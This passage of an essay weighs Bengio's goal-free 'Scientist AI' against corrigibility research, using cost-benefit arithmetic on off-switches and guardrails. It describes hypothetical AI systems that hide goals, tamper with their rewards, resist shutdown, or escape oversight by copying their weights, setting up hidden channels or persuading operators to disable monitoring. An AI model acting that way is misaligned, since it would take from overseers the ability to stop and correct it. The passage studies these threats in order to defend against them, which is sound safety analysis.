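But they judged Scientist AI safe from hidden aims because a system without agency has no aims to hide. A backstop against hidden goals matters only once that assumption has failed, when the Predictor could be deceptive and representation engineering is at its weakest. A switch that cuts the power when a transmission line overheats would be a better backstop than representation engineering, because it doesn't depend on what is happening inside the neural network.

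### The case against backstops

**False confidence.** NASA knew that the O-ring seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters were a problem, but every O-ring had a backup. Downer argues that having backups contributed to the decision to launch Challenger in 1986. A developer with an off-switch might similarly put less effort into checking whether a system has goals. If that raised the chance that the system has a goal from 5 to 7 percent, a switch that failed 80 percent of the time would leave a risk of 5.6 percent, higher than the 5 percent risk with no switch. A switch that failed 10 percent of the time would leave a risk of 0.7 percent. The danger is greatest when people believe a weak backstop is strong. Developers can limit this danger by deciding whether a Predictor is fit for release as if it had no switch.

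Downer also objects to the multiplication itself, because it lets engineers claim reliability far beyond what they could test. He says aviation regulators in practice rely more on the long record of similar, earlier aircraft. Scientist AI has no such record, so the calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe.

Extra parts make a system more complex and can fail in new ways. Downer imagines a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of losing the plane is 10 percent with one engine, 2.8 percent with two and 3.9 percent with four. It rises again with four because each added engine might explode. Automatic off-switches on a power grid involve the same trade-off, since each one raises the chance of stopping a dangerous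 agent, but also the chance of cutting off a healthy one without warning.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers, guards may become less alert when they count on each other, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated these effects in *How a System Backfires*. Infiltrators could make security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the facility more exposed to an infiltrator.

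Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a reason for care but had not shown that more guards make a site less safe. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one guard performing effectively is enough to protect the site, protection peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard *multiplies* everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then rises to about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. He recommended using mock attacks to measure the effect of adding guards. A developer could similarly run shutdown drills with two, four and eight people authorized to stop the system, and record how often someone stops it in time and how often someone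 stops it by mistake.

Work on a backstop might draw money and talent away from making AI systems goal-free, and so slow that work. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, offers a way to divide a budget between layers of defence. When a disaster has to get through every layer, its probability is the product of the layers' failure rates, so halving any one of them halves the total. The money should therefore go wherever the next halving costs least.

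Each halving of the chance that the system has a harmful goal might cost $10 million. Better drills might halve the off-switch's failure rate for $1 million, but a second halving might cost $4 million and a third $16 million. If the combined risk starts at 0.005, a developer who spends $20 million on goal-freeness alone halves it twice, to 0.00125. Another who spends $15 million to halve the chance of a harmful goal once and the switch's failure rate twice cuts the risk to about 0.0006. The next halving would then cost $10 million through goal-freeness and $16 million through the switch, so the next dollar should go to goal-freeness.

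Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a failure rate close to 100 percent may be much harder to halve than a small one. That favors goal-freeness if the switch fails 80 percent of the time against a system that resists. They also note that their method ignores interactions between layers, such as when a backstop makes people careless. The method counts only disasters that must pass through both layers, so it leaves out the misuse and honest mistakes that an off-switch can also stop.

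A sensitive off-switch interrupts good work, and people may disable it. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) observes that the most dedicated workers defeat safety measures that get in the way of the job, for example by propping open locked doors with wastebaskets. Hospital staff who lose their Predictor twice a week to false alarms will look for a way around the switch. The developer should therefore count false stops as a drawback of the safeguard and, if they are frequent, assume a higher failure rate for the switch.

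### Costs and benefits of each safeguard

For an off-switch, the calculation has to include faults that involve no goal, which were far more common than resistance in Perez's data. In this example, the chance of such a fault is 10 percent, and the two problems never occur together:

| What goes wrong | Chance | Chance that the switch fails | Harm despite the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Predictor has a harmful goal and resists | 5% | 80% | 4% |
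| The Predictor has a serious fault but no goal | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Either | 15% | | 5% |

The switch cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, nine of which come from stopping faults that don't involve a goal. If the harm would cost $100 million, the switch saves $10 million on average, while a dozen false stops at $100,000 each would cost only $1.2 million. An off-switch is therefore worth having even if it rarely works against a system that resists.

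An incentive-level safeguard, such as training a system to be neutral about shutdown, would act on the first row of the table. If it held in half the cases where a goal appeared, the switch would fail 10 percent of the time in those cases and 80 percent in the rest, or 45 percent on average. The risk from goals would fall from 4 to 2.25 percent, and the total from 5 to 3.25 percent. This gain of 1.75 points is much smaller than the switch's, and damage to the Predictor's answers could cancel it, because operators who are falsely reassured about faults will press the switch less often. If the switch's failure rate for ordinary faults rose from 10 to 27.5 percent, the gain would disappear. Neutrality training could easily do that much damage if it made half of a Predictor's fault reports falsely reassuring.

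Keeping the safeguard in reserve avoids this drawback. Dung and Mai recommend this approach for Thornley's neutral agents, so that developers can switch to that kind of training if resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem. But if audits caught only half of the goals in time, the gain would halve, to about 0.9 points.

A research program costs much more than either, but any developer can use its results. Imagine a $50 million program with a 20 percent chance of finding a method that halves the switch's failure rate against resisting systems, from 80 to 40 percent. For one Predictor with a 5 percent chance of a harmful goal, the expected reduction in risk is

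0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.004

With $100 million at stake, that is worth $400,000, far less than the program costs. If an ordinary agent, which has goals by design, had a 10 percent chance of resisting shutdown in a serious incident, the same research would be worth $800,000 per agent. The total benefit would be $80 million for a hundred such agents, enough to justify the program, but $40 million for a hundred Predictors, which is not quite enough. The benefit depends as much on the stakes as on the number of systems. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the benefit for two Predictors would be enough to pay for the program.

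Dung and Mai's main worry about Scientist AI also supports doing corrigibility research. They expect its systems to be less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong incentive to build something else. Adding a backstop to a Predictor would not help with that, but corrigibility research could make the agents that companies build instead easier to stop.

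## Where Scientist AI proponents and corrigibility researchers differ

Most of the numbers in those calculations are guesses, and researchers who guess differently will want to build and fund different things. But the Scientist AI team and corrigibility researchers agree on more than you would expect from their different projects.

### What both sides accept

Bengio and colleagues discussed shutdown in 2025 while explaining why they distrust agents that learn from rewards. They compared such an agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it grows up and realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. An AI might similarly learn to write high scores into the computer memory that holds its rewards, and it would then have to stop people from turning it off. Citing Thornley, they wrote that partly for this reason "merely engineering a reliable shutdown button has proved difficult".

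Bengio's team also asked whether to look for better ways to contain an AI or to avoid training one that would want to escape. Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and their colleagues had faced the same choice in 2015, and both groups prefer to remove the AI's incentive to resist. Bengio's team tries to do this by building AI without goals, while corrigibility researchers try to change what an agent's goals give it reason to do.

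The proponents also plan for the failure of their own design. They restricted both affordances and goals for redundancy, and they propose using a second instance of Scientist AI to judge whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm. This would be a weak safeguard if both instances ran the same network, because they would have the same blind spots. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin criticized having a model monitor itself and said that a monitor built differently would be a more independent judge. Bengio completely agreed. By the same reasoning, a different team should build the guard for a Scientist AI, using a different training method.

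In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave escape from human oversight as an example of a harm their safety argument should cover. A system would escape oversight if it copied its weights to an outside server, set up hidden communication channels or persuaded operators to disable monitoring. Soares's requirements for a corrigible agent address many of the same behaviors. The main difference is that Soares wants the agent itself to accept correction, while Bengio wants a separate check to block any action that threatens people's control.

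Bengio also told the Guardian in December 2025 that people must keep the ability to shut AI systems down. He gave this as a reason not to grant them legal rights.

Some researchers work on both problems. Rubi Hudson, who devised the goal transformation that makes agents accept updates, also co-authored *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023), a study of how to use predictive models safely. In their summary, Hubinger and colleagues concluded that such models pose "the easiest inner alignment problem that we are aware of" because the prediction objective is simple. (Inner alignment means getting a trained network to pursue the objective its developers trained it on, rather than another goal that happened to produce good results in training.) They also warned there of "potentially fatal safety problems".

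### Can a very capable predictor stay free of goals?

Hubinger and his co-authors are hopeful about predictors but don't assume a network that predicts well is only a predictor. They list other things a language model might be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They write that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", because it could do anything in a new situation.

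They also describe a danger that exists even if the predictor has no goals. Suppose researchers ask a language model to predict an influential medical paper from 2040. The model may predict that AI systems will write most papers by then, and some of those systems may have aims of their own. An accurate prediction could then be a paper that a hostile AI would write, including content meant to get readers to do what that AI wants.

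Scientist AI has a possible answer to this. Hubinger and colleagues assume that people can ask only what a predictor would observe, such as the text of a web page, and not directly about the facts behind it. Bengio's rewriting step is meant to remove that limit. People would ask whether a treatment works, and the system would treat the 2040 paper as a claim. This depends on how well the network can distinguish "x is true" from "someone said x", especially on subjects where the training data contain almost no confirmed facts.

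The two groups also disagree about whether the posterior itself could favor a theory with a hidden agenda. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that this is unlikely because the prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. Ten bits of hidden instructions would divide the prior probability by 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. They also expect an agenda to make predictions worse, because a network with limited computing power would have less left for predicting if it used some to plan a takeover.

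The penalty is fixed, however, while the evidence grows with the data. If a theory ten bits longer than its rival fitted the whole dataset twelve bits better, it would end up four times as probable. In a dataset of a million records, a twelve-bit advantage is about 0.00001 bits per record. The argument therefore depends on the claim that an agenda does not improve prediction at all. The critics on LessWrong who think of goal-seekers as general problem solvers expect that an agenda would improve it, and Bengio and colleagues say that the threat needs more research.

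Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare the ability and honesty of each with those of an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same data. If the larger Predictors in such a series changed their answers about their own faults more often than smaller ones when an honest answer would lead to shutdown, that would be strong evidence against Bengio's claim that more computing power makes the design safer. If no such trend appeared, critics would have to explain why goals should emerge only in models larger than any tested.

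Experiments on small models can't settle the question for superintelligence, which Bengio also hopes to make safe. Hubinger and colleagues recommend predictors only for tasks at or slightly above human level, so good results would support their position sooner than his.

### Will people leave it as a tool?

The oldest objection to goal-free AI comes from a debate about "tool AI". In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why developers couldn't build something like Google Maps, which finds a route but leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that a system which plans solutions to hard problems must search an enormous number of plans and rank them by some standard. People can't fully check a plan that is too complicated to understand, so the standard has to be right even if the system never acts. A critic on LessWrong applied the same point to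 Scientist AI, arguing that if somebody asks it how to cure cancer, one of the steps in its answer might be to build an agent.

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen added an economic argument. He expected agents to outcompete tools because needing a person's approval for every step slows a system down, and because a system that chooses its own experiments and computations learns faster than one that studies whatever data it is given.

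Bengio and colleagues replied to this kind of argument in 2025 with a plan for doing science without an agent. Scientist AI would propose theories that explain the existing data and estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty between them. People would run the best experiments and add the results to the data. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment gives a positive result 90 percent of the time if the first theory is true and 10 percent of the time if the second is. Another gives 60 and 40 percent. The expected reduction in uncertainty is

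1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits for the first experiment
1 − H(0.6) = 0.03 bits for the second

where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a yes-or-no result is, with a maximum of 1 bit for a fair coin. The first experiment is about 18 times as informative, and the calculation requires only honest probabilities.

This also partly answers critics who say that an AI must act to learn what causes what, because records alone show only which things occur together. The people who run the experiments supply the missing actions. Bengio added in the interview that the training data could include records of other agents' actions and the results. He thinks a model that learns causes might even be more capable than current models, since causes stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then have good reason to invest in the approach. Bengio answered that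 companies are too absorbed in short-term competition to consider a different method. Neither the companies' lack of interest nor Bengio's explanation for it is strong evidence about capability.

Gwern's argument about speed is harder to answer. A laboratory that lets software choose, run and interpret experiments will finish more of them than one that waits for people, so it has a reason to connect Scientist AI directly to its equipment. The system would then be pursuing information as a goal. Bengio and colleagues warned that such a system might tamper with the sources of its information, and suggested having it reason about a hypothetical world in which its own computations play no part. Bengio told Wiblin that automating the choice of experiments enters "the realm of agentic systems".

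Bengio has since moved closer to his critics' view of the economic demand for agents. He told Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals", and he plans to offer a safe one built from the Predictor. They still disagree about whether that agent would be as safe as the Predictor. Yudkowsky's argument suggests it would not be, since a search for the best plan will also find plans that the guardrail wrongly accepts. Bengio proposes to address this by training the planner and the guardrail together.

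Researchers could test this disagreement by giving the planner much more computing power while keeping the guardrail the same, then measuring how often the planner chooses harmful plans that the guardrail has cleared. A steep rise in that rate would suggest that joint training had not solved Yudkowsky's problem. If the rate stayed low over a large increase in computing power, his argument would be much weaker against this design.

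Gwern's forecast is partly about what customers will do. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that banks, the military and other cautious users might want a safer system even if it was less capable. If they used a Predictor for several years without adding a planner, the forecast would look too strong. If companies added planners soon after buying it, that would support his view and make corrigibility research more relevant to Scientist AI than its designers intended.

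### Can anyone make an agent corrigible?

Corrigibility researchers disagree about this among themselves. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that corrigibility conflicts with the patterns of thought that make a system good at reaching goals. He compared the task to trying to make a system that has learned arithmetic say, as a special exception, that 222 plus 222 is 555. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely and called for an international halt.

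Harms is more hopeful, provided that corrigibility is an agent's only goal. Thornley has the easier aim of making agents neutral about how long they run, and experiments so far partly support this approach.

Bengio is pessimistic about fixing agents that learned from rewards. He calls the companies' efforts "a game of cat and mouse" in which the mouse is growing, and he once showed a room of specialists a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil". He objects to the current methods because nobody can guarantee they will work, though he told Wiblin that nobody, himself included, can guarantee they will fail.

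If Yudkowsky is right that corrigibility is unnatural for a capable goal-seeker, that is a reason to use systems without goals wherever possible. It also counts against the agentic Scientist AI, which will have a goal and will need to leave people in control while pursuing it. Bengio plans to describe loss of control in ordinary language and have the guardrail block any plan too likely to cause it, so he doesn't need a mathematical definition of corrigibility.

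The guardrail is also supposed to handle vague language cautiously. Suppose a plan would move a company's backup copies of an AI to a country whose courts don't enforce shutdown orders. The guardrail might assign a 90 percent probability that "people's ability to shut it down" refers only to technical means, which the move does not affect, and a 10 percent probability that it includes legal power, which the move removes. Averaged over both readings, the chance of a violation is 10 percent, which a lenient threshold of 15 percent would allow. Under the rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, the guardrail evaluates each plausible reading separately and would block the plan because a violation is certain under one of them.

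Soares and Yudkowsky would probably reply that a clever planner will look for plans that threaten people's control in ways no listed interpretation covers. Bengio's team accepts an imperfect definition of harm, so it can't rule out such plans. Both research programs therefore face the same difficulty with this agent, though one puts the rule in a guardrail and the other in the agent's goals.

Yudkowsky's pessimism would be harder to defend if a trained agent kept accepting shutdown as it became more capable, on long tasks with real tools and even when resisting would greatly help it. Thornley's position would be weaker if ordinary skill training after neutrality training brought back resistance to shutdown. Current experiments could test for both results, and either would affect Bengio's case too. An inexpensive, reliable way to make ordinary agents accept shutdown would remove one reason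 for replacing them, although it would not make them honest.

### Who has to prove what?

Bengio applies the precautionary principle, which says people should act with caution, even without proof of danger, when an action might lead to catastrophe and nobody knows how likely that is. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1 percent chance of something going terribly wrong "is not acceptable to me". He puts the burden on companies that build agents, and for deceptive behavior he wants safety on the scale of 99.999 percent as AI approaches superintelligence. Wiblin said he would probably accept a little more risk, perhaps 1 percent, because AI could also help reduce other dangers. Bengio answered that his figure covered only deceptive behavior.

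Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the people who predict that AI systems will resist shutdown. Bengio thinks a possible disaster scenario is enough to justify precautions, and Thorstad disagrees. They could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what to do until more arrives.

Corrigibility researchers can argue that, by his own precautionary reasoning, Bengio should keep the off-switch and other backstops that do no harm until someone has good evidence about the two factors on which his safety theorem depends. Nobody can compute these factors, and Bengio relies on theory to go beyond what testing can show. To show by testing alone that a Predictor deceives people in fewer than one case in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a single deception. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including situations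 in which deception would be advantageous.

The principle is less helpful when two precautions conflict. Shutdown training could distort a Predictor's answers, so a cautious person could argue for or against it. The most useful evidence would come from comparing Predictors with and without the training. If the trained Predictors were just as accurate about their own faults, Bengio's team would have less reason to refuse the training. If they were less accurate, the case for training the Predictor itself would be much weaker.

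Soares and Yudkowsky set a standard that no present method meets, including their own group's work on corrigibility. Finding a hidden goal in a small Predictor would confirm their fears, but finding none would hardly reassure them, because they would expect a dangerous superintelligence to behave well in tests, and people may get only one attempt at controlling it.

### What should people fund first?

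Wiblin described how many people in AI safety decide what to work on. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent and fixing the worst faults in current systems would cut it to 10 percent, those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk. On this reasoning, a completely different design that removed the remaining 10 points would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that "in the logarithm domain, it's infinitely better".

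Their disagreement is partly about arithmetic. Wiblin's comparison favors the fixes because it counts them first. Imagine that a disaster has to get past both the fixes and a Scientist AI guardrail, that the fixes stop four in five disasters, and that the guardrail stops nine in ten:

| What people adopt | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Fixes only | 10% |
| Guardrail only | 5% |
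| Both | 1% |

The guardrail saves 45 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, although it cuts the risk by the same proportion in both cases. Bengio's way of counting is closer to the rule from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, which is to spend money wherever the next halving of the risk costs least. The invented figures also assume that the guardrail works and that it and the fixes fail independently. If the guardrail had only a one in five chance of working, adding it to the fixes would save 1.8 points on average. Whether that is a good investment depends on its cost, and Bengio thinks his program needs only a fraction of what companies spend now.

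Scientist AI and corrigibility research compete little for money and are more likely to compete for researchers. Thornley's collaborators tested their method by fine-tuning small open models, whereas Bengio says that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars, more than LawZero can afford. Bengio also says that the different approaches are "not mutually exclusive".

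Which research to fund first depends on how soon powerful agents arrive. Companies will keep using ordinary agents until LawZero can offer a safe one, which may take years. A funder who expects dangerous agents soon therefore has reason to first fund ways to make them accept shutdown, while one who expects a longer wait can put more money into a new design.

Soares and Yudkowsky would first fund efforts to win an international halt. Bengio also wants more time, and he has asked companies not to use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation. He also wants more research on how countries that distrust each other could verify an AI treaty. Such a treaty would give LawZero time to train and test a full-scale Predictor before anyone had to rely on it. If negotiations fail, companies' existing agents will become more capable while Scientist AI is still in development, and the case for funding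 corrigibility research now will be stronger.
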